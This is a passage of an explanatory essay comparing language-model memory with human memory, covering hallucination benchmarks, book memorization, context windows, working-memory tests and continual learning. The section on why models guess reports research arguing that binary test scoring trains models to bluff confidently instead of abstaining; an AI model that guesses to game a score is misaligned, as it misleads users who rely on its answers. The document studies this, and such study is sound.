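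The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy. On the revised set of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable was the most accurate, with 68% of answers right. Its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

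Fable 5.1 could recall more, but Gemini 4 Carbon was the safer source. Of the answers that were plainly right or plainly wrong, about three in four of Fable's were right, compared with more than nine in ten of Carbon's. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model recalls well. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost all of them.

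Neither test has a matched human baseline, but we can roughly estimate how a person would do on AA-Omniscience. A specialist who knew every answer in one of the 42 topics and left the rest blank would get about 2.4% right if the topics were equal in size. That is very low for breadth, but it would give a net score of 2.4 with a hallucination rate of zero, which was good enough for the top four in November 2025. A year later the best models are far ahead of this specialist on the net score, though most of them still give wrong answers where the specialist would leave a blank.

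Letting a model look things up reduces its errors but still leaves many. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, an early-2026 test with 950 opening questions and two follow-ups to each. Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, web search mostly stopped it from inventing papers, cutting its rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. But it still often got the papers' contents wrong. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of its claims, down from 83.9% without search.

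### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. It occurs only when the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it, and then answers anyway.

The second step starts in pretraining, because biographies rarely continue with "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this as a classification problem. If a model can't tell true statements from false ones of the same kind, some of what it produces will be false. Birthdays follow no rule, so 6 March and 9 October are equally plausible to a model that hasn't learned a stranger's date of birth.

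Later training could teach models to decline in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches them to guess, because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while a refusal earns zero. A model tuned to do well on such tests should therefore guess every time, as a student should on an exam without negative marking.

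If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3, the threshold would be 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt similar scoring, since one more hallucination test will do little while every other test rewards bluffing.

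The argument is convincing about incentives, and it fits the wide differences between models. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, so a model can learn to decline to answer instead of guessing. But better scoring would replace wrong answers with refusals, not right answers. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on Wikipedia facts to failed recall of facts it had stored, and the remedy for those errors is better retrieval.

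Some neurologists and AI researchers prefer the word "confabulation" for models' false answers. In medicine it describes patients, often with amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome, who fill gaps in their memory with invented events and believe them. Asked about yesterday, such a patient may describe a trip to the office although he has been in hospital for months. Both patients and models produce fluent, false answers with no intention to deceive, but these tests don't settle whether a model believes anything.

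Healthy people usually have some sense that a memory is missing. Hardly anyone would volunteer a precise birthday for a stranger. People can also often predict that they would recognize an answer they can't recall, an ability psychologists call the feeling of knowing. But this sense is far from perfect. People who say they are certain of an answer to a general-knowledge question are wrong more often than their certainty warrants, and the students who remembered broken glass had no sign that their memory was wrong. People's advantage over machines is greatest when they know nothing at all about something, and much smaller when they half remember it.

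### Reciting a book

Word-for-word recall is the hardest test, since a paraphrase doesn't count. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured it in Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They estimated that for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the model would reproduce a 50-token passage word for word at least half the time when given the text just before it. In a later version of the paper, they extracted nearly the whole book from the model, starting with the book's first few words.

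That novel is an extreme case. By the same measure, the model had memorized only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. Cooper and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorized most books, in whole or in part. A model seems to memorize a text when copies and quotations of it recur throughout the training data.

Trained people can memorize a text as long as the first Harry Potter book, which has about 77,000 words. The Quran is about the same length, and a great many Muslims know it by heart in Arabic. Psychologists have tested John Basinger, an American who began memorizing Milton's *Paradise Lost* at 58 and took more than eight years to learn its 60,000 words. In his seventies, when given two lines from anywhere in the poem, he could recite the next ten with nearly 90% of the words correct.

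Basinger and Llama can't be ranked against each other because their recall was scored too differently. Basinger's score is the share of words he got right, while a single wrong word in 50 tokens would count as a failure for Llama. He also set out to learn one poem and rehearsed it for years, whereas nobody intended Llama to memorize a novel.

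## How does a model's context window compare with human working memory?

A person multiplying 23 by 7 without paper uses working memory to hold 140 while working out 21 and adding the two. Reciting *Paradise Lost* relies instead on memories that took years to build. A context window can hold far more than working memory can, but its size doesn't show that a model is better at keeping track of things that change.

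### Seven items or four chunks

Psychologists often measure the limit of working memory as a span, the longest list a person can repeat in order immediately after hearing it. In 1956 George Miller noted that people manage about seven items. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, he asked whether it was only a coincidence that people can also tell apart just six or seven categories of a single quality, such as loudness.

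Nelson Cowan later revised the limit to about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one, usually because they already know it. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks. The same review shows that the limit varies with the material. People can repeat around eight digits or close to six concrete words, but can hold only four or five colours or one or two shaded cubes.

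The figure of seven is higher than four because grouping and prior knowledge normally help people remember more. When these aids are minimized, the limit is three to five items, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan stopped volunteers from silently rehearsing a list. The volunteers consistently recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair of words.

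Experts get round the limit by making their chunks bigger. In a study published in 1980, Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, whose span was seven digits. After 20 months he could repeat 79. A keen runner, he turned groups of digits into running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the researchers switched to letters, his span dropped back to about six. He had learned to use long-term memory to pack more into each chunk, without enlarging his working memory.

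### How a model uses its window

A language model has no such bottleneck on the way in. Every token in the window stays there, and the model consults the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention each time it produces a new one. It computes a score for every earlier token, according to how well that token matches what the current step needs. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

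weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

Suppose three earlier tokens score 5, 2 and 1. Their weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The model averages the tokens' contents using these weights, so the result comes almost entirely from the first token. A large model does this many times in each layer, with different scores each time.

Computation grows quickly with the length of a text because the model has to compare each token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. Developers have found variants that need less computation, but longer prompts still cost more. *GPT-6 Astra*, a price list from Amazon's cloud service AWS, gives a rate of $10 per million input tokens in a 272,000-token window and $20 in the full window. At the higher rate, a prompt of 900,000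 tokens costs $18, excluding the model's output.

A window of about a million tokens is now standard among leading models. Anthropic lists that size for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even the cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) equates a million tokens with about 555,000 English words. For older Claude models, a million tokens held about 750,000 words, because those models split the same text into fewer tokens. At 300 words a page, 555,000 words fill 1,850 pages, or about seven copies of the first Harry Potter novel. A person reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 40 hours to read them.

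### Is the window perfect recall?

People often describe the context window as perfect recall. Whether that is true depends on what the model has to find.

The easiest test of a context window is to hide one odd sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. In 2024, Google reported recall above 99% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at up to a million tokens. OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra no longer include the test. The software company CodingFleet calls it "essentially a search bar test", which is fair because nothing else in the text looks like the answer.

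Finding one of several similar items is harder. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a benchmark, MRCR, in which a long artificial conversation contains the same request several times and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. For example, the conversation might contain eight poems on the same topic, with the question about the fourth. The model has to tell the poems apart and keep track of their order.

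The third kind of test requires reasoning over facts scattered through the window. GraphWalks, for example, fills the prompt with connections between points in a network. In the easier tasks, the model must find the points that lead directly to a given one. In the harder tasks, it must find all the points a certain number of steps away, which is like finding every station exactly three stops from Oxford when the train lines are scattered across a thousand pages. The score, called F1, penalizes both missing points and wrong ones.

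The MRCR scores below come from OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The GraphWalks scores come from Anthropic's June 2026 report on its Mythos 5 model, as quoted by Agentpedia.

| Test | Model | Input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 256,000–512,000 | 100% |
| MRCR, eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 512,000–1 million | 96.3% |
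| MRCR, eight similar items | GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000–1 million | 73.8% |
| GraphWalks, direct connections | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 97.5 |
| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Mythos 5 | 256,000 | 91.1 |
| GraphWalks, several steps | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 million | 79.4 |

At least the best model now has close to perfect recall when finding items in its context window, but it is less reliable at combining them. In the spring of 2026, recall was far from perfect. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists MRCR scores from 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, with eight items and a million tokens. The size of a context window is how much text a model will accept, which is a poor guide to how much it can use.

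### Models on a human memory test

Researchers have also given language models a working-memory test designed for people. In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task, the last letter of "T, K, T" is a match. People have to keep updating a short list of recent letters in their heads, and they get much worse as *n* rises.

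*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 did badly at 2-back and 3-back tasks, and estimated its capacity at about three items, similar to a person's. But *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) showed that weak models often did the wrong task, for example comparing each letter with the one just before it instead of the one two or three places back. GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and drift from the task as its mistakes accumulated, while the best models kept to the right task. At least part of the apparent limit therefore came from misunderstanding the instructions.

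Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, reduced that problem by showing each model three solved examples and filling in the correct answers during the task. The 15 models had 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Their median sensitivity, a score on which 0 means guessing, fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. For an unbiased model with equal numbers of matches and non-matches, that would be a drop from about 90% correct to 60%.

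Like people, the models gave false matches mostly for lures, letters that had appeared at nearly the right distance back. In the 2-back task, they typically gave false matches for 79% of lures that were one place off and 4% of other non-matches.

A person may fail because they have forgotten a letter, but the models still had every letter in their context windows. Gong found that when models missed a true match at 2-back, their attention had gone to the wrong place only 16% of the time, so misdirected attention probably doesn't explain most of these misses. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could also distinguish matches from lures almost perfectly, although the models barely distinguished them in their answers.

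When Gong then intervened on the models, sharpening attention hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved sensitivity in 42 of 43 cases. The largest model's 3-back score rose from 1.60 to 3.38. So these models can find the right letter, but other letters interfere when they use it to decide whether there is a match.

This is good evidence about small models that must answer immediately, but little evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger and can write out the sequence before they answer.

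### When old values get in the way

In psychology, proactive interference is when something learned earlier gets in the way of something newer, such as when a person keeps typing an old password. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tests language models for this. The model reads a stream of text that gives values for 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: seascape". Each category receives between 3 and 400 values, shuffled together with those of the others. The model then has to give the latest value in every category.

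Accuracy fell steadily each time the number of updates doubled. At first, most wrong answers were older values from the right category, but at very high loads models also invented values. To check that length alone did not cause the errors, Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and changed how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time with two categories and less than 5% with 46.

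Telling the model to forget the earlier values did little to help. Errors clustered around the instruction, as if it had drawn attention to the values it was meant to cancel. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the assistant answered, which made everything before it look like a finished task. With this exchange added, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45.

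*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to the design of attention, in which every stored entry takes part in every calculation and nothing selectively suppresses old ones. Under the formula for attention weights, old entries could therefore take weight away from the latest one. If the latest value scores 5 and 49 older ones score 4 each, the latest gets only about 5% of the weight. A model can learn to score old values much lower, but Gong's results suggest that directing attention to the right value doesn't solve the whole problem.

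Later models did better, though not all of them. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave a similar test to 39 models, with up to 300 values per category. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. On their summary score, which has a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 170.3, GPT-5 99.2 and OpenAI's older o1 22.0.

The o1 score of 22.0 is odd. A model would get that score if it always gave the latest value correctly with 3 values and never with 10 or more, yet o1 could still give the *first* value perfectly after 300. A failure this abrupt may have a cause other than memory, such as misreading the question. Still, all 39 models were better at recalling the first value than the latest, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget the older one.

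The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, so the studies can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 still fails. Astra's MRCR results suggest the problem has shrunk, since that test also surrounds the answer with similar items. But eight poems are far fewer than 300 values in each of 46 categories, and models in MRCR have to retrieve only one item at a time.

### Fifty updates

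Suppose a storeroom manager calls out the number of chairs in stock fifty times during an afternoon, and at five o'clock someone asks for the current number.

A person who is paying attention replaces each number with the next and needs to hold only one at a time, so the fiftieth update is hardly more difficult than the fifth. Wang and Sun cite earlier experiments in which people's recall of the latest value levelled off instead of collapsing as old values accumulated. But an interruption such as a phone call could make them forget the current number, and they would be very unlikely to remember an earlier one, such as the seventeenth.

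A *model* has all fifty numbers in its window. If it had to report only one item, even Llama 4 Maverick would probably get it right, and the model could also look up the seventeenth number. If the manager called out the stock of 46 different items, o1's score implies that it would get all of them wrong after fifty updates each. Claude 4.5 Opus would get at least 84% right, assuming that its accuracy never improved as updates were added. A person without paper would do very badly too, since 46 items are far more than four chunks.

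A person with a notepad would write down 46 items, crossing out each old number and writing the new one beside it. If the manager spoke slowly enough, they could answer almost perfectly at five o'clock. The crossing out matters more than the paper because it leaves only one current number for each item. A model with external notes can do the same by overwriting a line in a file, and the two would then differ mostly in speed and care.

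### Working memory or an open book?

A context window can hold 555,000 words and human working memory only a handful of chunks, but the two totals measure different things. A single chunk can stand for a whole body of knowledge, as "007" does for anyone who has seen the films. The human limit also applies to what a person can keep in mind without looking at the material, whereas a model has the text in its context window available the whole time.

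For storage, an open book is a better comparison to the context window than working memory is, because the words stay on the page and the reader can go back to any of them. It is then fairer to compare the model with a person who has the same 1,850 pages, a pencil and enough time. That person could also find the fourth poem or trace the train lines. The model would still be much faster, since just reading the pages would take a person a working week.

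The book comparison fails when the task is to keep track of changes. A reader with a book still needs working memory to decide which of several statements is current, and a model similarly needs some way to pick out the current value and ignore the rest. The n-back and interference tests are the relevant evidence here, and they show a limit well below the size of the window in the models tested so far. A person does well with one or two changing values, while the better models can follow dozens with some errors.

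OpenAI reports that in its programming tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. Keeping a model's reasoning from one step to the next can also make a large difference to its performance. Willison notes that Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning, and 62.7% with the default harness.

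## Can a model go on learning after training, as people do?

Notes can help a model complete a long job, but its weights don't change during the work. People do change as they work. Someone who joins an accounts team in January is usually quicker and makes fewer mistakes by June, and can still do what they could do in January. Continual learning means improving in this way through a sequence of experiences, without losing earlier knowledge. A developer could try to give a released model this ability by continuing to train it, but training a neural network on something new tends to damage what it learned before.

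### Why new learning overwrites old

A tiny network might score whether an animal can fly, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It has one weight for being a bird and one for having a red breast, and it adds up the weights for the features the animal has. Both weights start at 0.

The network first learns that robins fly. A robin is a bird and has a red breast, so training raises the weights for both features equally until each reaches 0.5 and the robin scores 1. Next the network learns that penguins don't fly. A penguin is a bird without a red breast, so training lowers the bird weight to 0, and the penguin correctly scores 0. But the robin's score has also dropped to 0.5, although the second lesson wasn't about robins.

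The network could have stored both facts, because a bird weight of 0 and a red-breast weight of 1 would give both animals the right score. Alternating the two lessons moves the weights towards these values. The robin scores 0.75 after another round of robins and then penguins, 0.875 after the next, and so on towards 1.

Catastrophic forgetting is the same problem on a larger scale. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add 1 to other digits and then to add 2. Within a few rounds of the second lesson, the network got most of the first one wrong. Children don't forget 1 + 4 when they learn 2 + 4. Language models have billions of weights, but their facts and skills still share them. Transformer notes that the problem is as hard to avoid in these models as in the early toy networks.

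### How brains largely avoid it

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the hippocampus transfers memories to the cortex slowly because a cortex that learned quickly would overwrite old knowledge, as in the robin example. The brain therefore has a fast learner and a slow one. The hippocampus stores each new event in a pattern of cells that overlaps little with the others, so new memories do little damage to old ones. It then repeatedly reinstates recent memories in the cortex, mixed with older ones, much as training can alternate between robins and penguins. Each repetition changes the cortex's synapses slightly.

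McClelland and colleagues taught a network about penguins after it had been trained on various animals and plants. When they taught it about penguins alone, it learned quickly but lost some of what it had learned about other animals. Mixing penguins in with the rest made learning slower but did very little damage. The account also explains why amnesia from damage to the hippocampus disrupts recent memories but spares remote ones, since the cortex would already have taken over the older memories.

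Recordings from animals give some idea of how the handover works. NYU Langone Health's *Newfound 'Switchboard' Helps the Brain Form New Memories Without Forgetting Older Ones* (2026) describes a study of six mice running along a track. About a quarter of the memory cells in one part of the hippocampus carried most of the incoming signals, then fired in a different pattern when sending signals on to the cortex. The same cells stayed active during sleep, in the bursts of activity that accompany replay. This shows how a brain could reuse cells without mixing up their signals, but it doesn't show that the arrangement protects a mouse's older memories.

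A modelling study by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues suggests another kind of protection, inside single nerve cells. A nerve cell receives signals through branches called dendrites. In the simulation, inhibitory cells let some branches change and kept the others fixed, depending on the context. This allowed one cell to take part in several overlapping memories through different branches, according to SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026), a summary from the Munich research cluster behind the work. The simulated network also used sound to tell apart things that looked alike. If the flying network worked this way, the penguin lesson would change one branch and leave the robin's branch unchanged. The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) notes that experiments have yet to confirm the mechanism in real brains.

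People do sometimes lose a whole body of knowledge. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues tested adults who had spoken Korean as children in Korea until French families adopted them. They were no better than French people who had never learned Korean at picking it out from other foreign languages. This loss took years without any Korean, whereas a network can lose a skill within minutes of further training.

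### Remedies for machines

The simplest remedy is **replay**, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. It works for the robin for the same reason it seems to work in the brain. But someone has to keep the old examples and use computing power to train on them again.

A second approach **protects important weights**. A 2017 method called elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight matters to the old task, then adds a penalty for changing it:

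total loss = loss on the new task + strength × sum of [importance × (change in weight)²]

If the penalty's strength and the importance of each weight are set to 1, and the loss is the squared error, the bird weight settles at 0.25. The penguin then scores 0.25 and the robin 0.75, so neither is quite right. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that a higher red-breast weight would make up for a lower bird weight. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) finds penalties even less effective in a simplified one-layer language model, where they change only how fast the model settles, while replay changes where it settles.

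**Self-distillation** uses a model as its own teacher. The teacher has the new fact or a worked example in its context window, and the student is the same model without it. Training moves the student's probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. Because the teacher answers much as the student already would, the weights should not have to change much.

Other researchers want parts of a network to **learn at different speeds**. In Google's Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues described at the end of 2024, the attached memory module tries at each step to recall what goes with the current input. A larger error, or surprise, causes a larger change in the module's weights:

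new memory = (1 − *f*) × old memory + *m* × last change − *s* × gradient of the error

Here *f* sets how fast old content fades, *m* how much of the last change carries over, and *s* the size of the new step. Carrying over part of the last change helps the memory keep both a surprising passage and what follows it. The memory normally starts afresh with each text, so Titans works more like a longer context window than like learning from months of experience.

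Nested Learning, which Behrouz and other Google researchers presented in November 2025, extends the idea to the whole model. Some blocks of weights update often and others rarely, so the fast ones can learn new material while the slow ones keep lasting knowledge. The design deliberately resembles the hippocampus and cortex. Their test model, Hope, did better than standard designs of similar size on language tasks, but it had only about a billion parameters.

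### Twenty facts in a row

The most direct test of continual learning is to teach a model one fact after another and check which ones it remembers. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using twenty invented facts and a model with 4 billion parameters. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use each fact as well as repeat it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine pot could hold liquid nitrogen.

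Researchers taught a model facts one after another, using two methods. In the first, the model saw the same statement of each fact repeatedly in two formats. In the second, it saw 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen, while the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46%. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

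O'Neill and colleagues found that a model remembered an earlier fact better when it learned new facts from varied examples rather than repeated statements. They taught it one fact in one of these ways, then ten more in either the same way or the other. The model still answered about 46% of questions on the first fact if the later ones came as varied examples, compared with about 8% if they came as repeated statements. How the first fact was taught made no clear difference, which suggests that varied examples don't work by fixing each fact more firmly.

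The model retained traces of the facts it could no longer give. In 54 cases it failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements. The original training had raised the log probability of a plain statement of that fact, and typically 69% of the increase remained. A similar share of the wrong answers gave the newest fact instead. A model drilled on one sentence seems to learn to produce that sentence whatever the question. The Korean adoptees may be a human parallel, since later research found that such adoptees learn to pronounce Korean sounds faster than beginners do.

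The paper's first version, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), reported that accuracy recovered to 77–80% when the forgotten fact was put in the prompt. Because the prompt supplied the answer, this result shows that the model could still use facts in its context window, but not that the stored copy was recoverable.

The other remedies did no better than varied examples. Self-distillation retained 13% when the teacher wrote the practice answers, and 27–31% when the student wrote them and the teacher supplied the probabilities. A method that steered each update away from earlier ones made no clear difference. Training on repeated statements changed the weights more than training on varied examples did, so some of the benefit of variety may come from changing the weights less.

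Nobody gave people the same test, and someone who read twenty odd facts about imaginary metals might well score below 46% a week later. But the model also got worse at general-knowledge and arithmetic questions, which doesn't happen to people when they learn a few facts like these.

### Learning a job from text

A model can also improve at a job with its weights fixed, if its context window holds a record of what happened before. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six kinds of work, including programming, forecasting disease outbreaks and poker. In one task, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A model that works this out early needs fewer trial searches later. Halfway through, the database changes,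 and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model could do well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compared each system with a version of itself that started every question afresh:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, achieving 25.4% of the possible gain with its full history left in the context window. It achieved 18.2% when it kept a notepad of lessons instead. GPT-5.4 achieved 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with the notepad. ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice, was the most expensive system and achieved 8.6%.

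Plain context produced the best scores, and Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats systems built to manage memory, but it did not do so in every pairing of model and system. With GPT-5.4, Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, matched plain context's gain of 20.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with the notepad than with plain context. Summaries can lose a detail that later matters, or preserve a mistake. Models often kept early wrong beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

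Experts checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable but did not take the test themselves, so there is no human score to compare with the 25.4%. The models also date from spring 2026, and newer ones use long contexts much better.

### Does changing the weights add anything?

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes directly. The researchers gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library or taking measurements in a simulated laboratory. The model made 16 attempts at each task before learning from it, and only these attempts counted towards the score, so any improvement came from earlier tasks.

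Without learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping successful past attempts in its context window raised this to 49.4%, while updating its weights through reinforcement learning alone raised it to 37.0%. Combining the two raised it to 51.6%, but the 2.2-point gain over keeping past attempts alone is small compared with the variation between runs. However, Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which attempts to keep, and adding weight updates raised the average success rate with all four.

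The two routes also taught different things. When the model could read past attempts, it spent less time looking up how the software worked, but it often skipped checks that the new task needed. On the last database task of one run, it submitted an answer without a single trial query in all 16 attempts, whereas the untaught model always ran one first. All the attempts failed anyway, because the grader required a row order that nobody had specified. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking while keeping the time saved on lookups. Text seems to have been enough to teach the model about the setting, but changing the weights did more to make it check its work.

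*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods under four kinds of change, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, and found none that worked everywhere.

| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | Automatic prompt rewriting gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
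| Some of the facts | Monthly snapshots of Wikipedia | Reinforcement learning gained on new facts without trading away unchanged ones | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company filings, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation's accuracy on future years rose to about 62% | Reinforcement learning got worse because chance results rewarded bad answers |
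| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | A playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Every method was close to failure on ten-step chains |

Self-distillation does well in two rows and badly in another largely because the teacher here was the model as it stood before the latest lesson, which kept the student close to what it had learned before. This helps when new data are noisy but hurts when a fact has changed. The 62% is weaker evidence than it looks, since few future years were left to predict by then.

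Asawa and colleagues tested leading models without changing their weights, and the experiments that did change weights used models hundreds of times smaller. Larger models may learn new facts with less damage, or the remedies may fail in other ways at that size.

### Are notes and long contexts enough?

A 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay by the show's host, Dwarkesh Patel, started much of the current dispute. Patel argued that models are useful on their first day but don't improve as an employee does, because users have no way to give them lasting feedback. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next, which would fail because no instructions would let a beginner play well at the first attempt.

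Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, but others thought the problem smaller. *Transformer* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that AI could keep progressing along its current path without the kind of continual learning Patel described.

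In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, Patel set out the best case for the opposing view, that a model could learn a job without changing its weights. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become worth their pay. If a context window could hold six months of experience, a model might learn the job from that context alone.

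Today's context windows are too small to hold six months of an employee's work. Someone who hears or reads 150 words a minute for four hours a day takes in about 4.5 million words over 125 working days, enough to fill about eight of Claude Fable 5.1's million-token windows, not counting anything the employee sees or does. Windows may well grow that much, but using what they hold is a harder problem. Models have been less reliable at combining facts scattered through a long text than at finding one of them, and over six months of work, later facts replace many earlier ones.

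Patel himself thought that learning has to get back into the weights. People compress what they learn instead of keeping a full transcript, which helps them apply it to new cases. He also thought it wasteful that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes on serving users while little of that experience improves the model. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik went further in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), arguing for a new design in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to switch between them. Malik also worked on the comparison of eight methods, which likewise concluded that rewriting prompts is not enough for most kinds of change.

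The argument about compression is plausible, but it does not show that today's weight updates achieve that compression. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on one sentence could often state a fact but not use it. Lampinen and colleagues found that models reason more flexibly about facts in context than about facts learned through fine-tuning. Context is clearly the better method at present for anything that someone can explain in writing, such as a database's odd column names. Learning the saxophone is a better argument for updating weights, because much of what a player learns can't be put into words. The model that stopped checking its answers is a small example of the same problem, because a record of successful work did not teach it when to check.

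Patel has since changed position on timing but not on this point. In December 2025 Patel told readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast that laboratories would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI might soon automate AI research, not because models had begun to learn on the job. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Both views can be true if automated researchers find a way to give models those abilities.

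### What companies had released by late 2026

Douglas's forecast for 2026 has not come true so far. No leading laboratory appears to have released a general-purpose model whose weights change as a particular user works with it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes language models as mostly static once deployed. The memory features in Claude and Codex save text for the model to read later.

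Models do learn from use between releases. OpenAI and Anthropic may train later models on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, so Patel's picture of wasted experience is somewhat exaggerated. In September 2025 the programming company Cursor described retraining its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. This is continual learning through the weights, but on a narrow task with a clear signal of success and a very large number of examples. Everyone also receives the same new weights, so the model learns what programmers in general accept, while a new colleague learns how one team works.

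## Does a skill learned in one setting carry over to another?

A new employee who doesn't yet know how the team works still brings skills from earlier jobs. Psychologists call the effect of learning one task on performance in another *transfer*. Transfer is near when the tasks are alike, such as driving a car and driving a van, and far when they have little in common, such as playing chess and doing school mathematics. It is negative when old learning makes a new task harder. For example, a driver who changes cars after years in one with the wiper and signal levers the other way round may turn on the wipers when they mean to signal.

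One way to measure transfer is to subtract:

transfer = score on the new task with the earlier training − score without it

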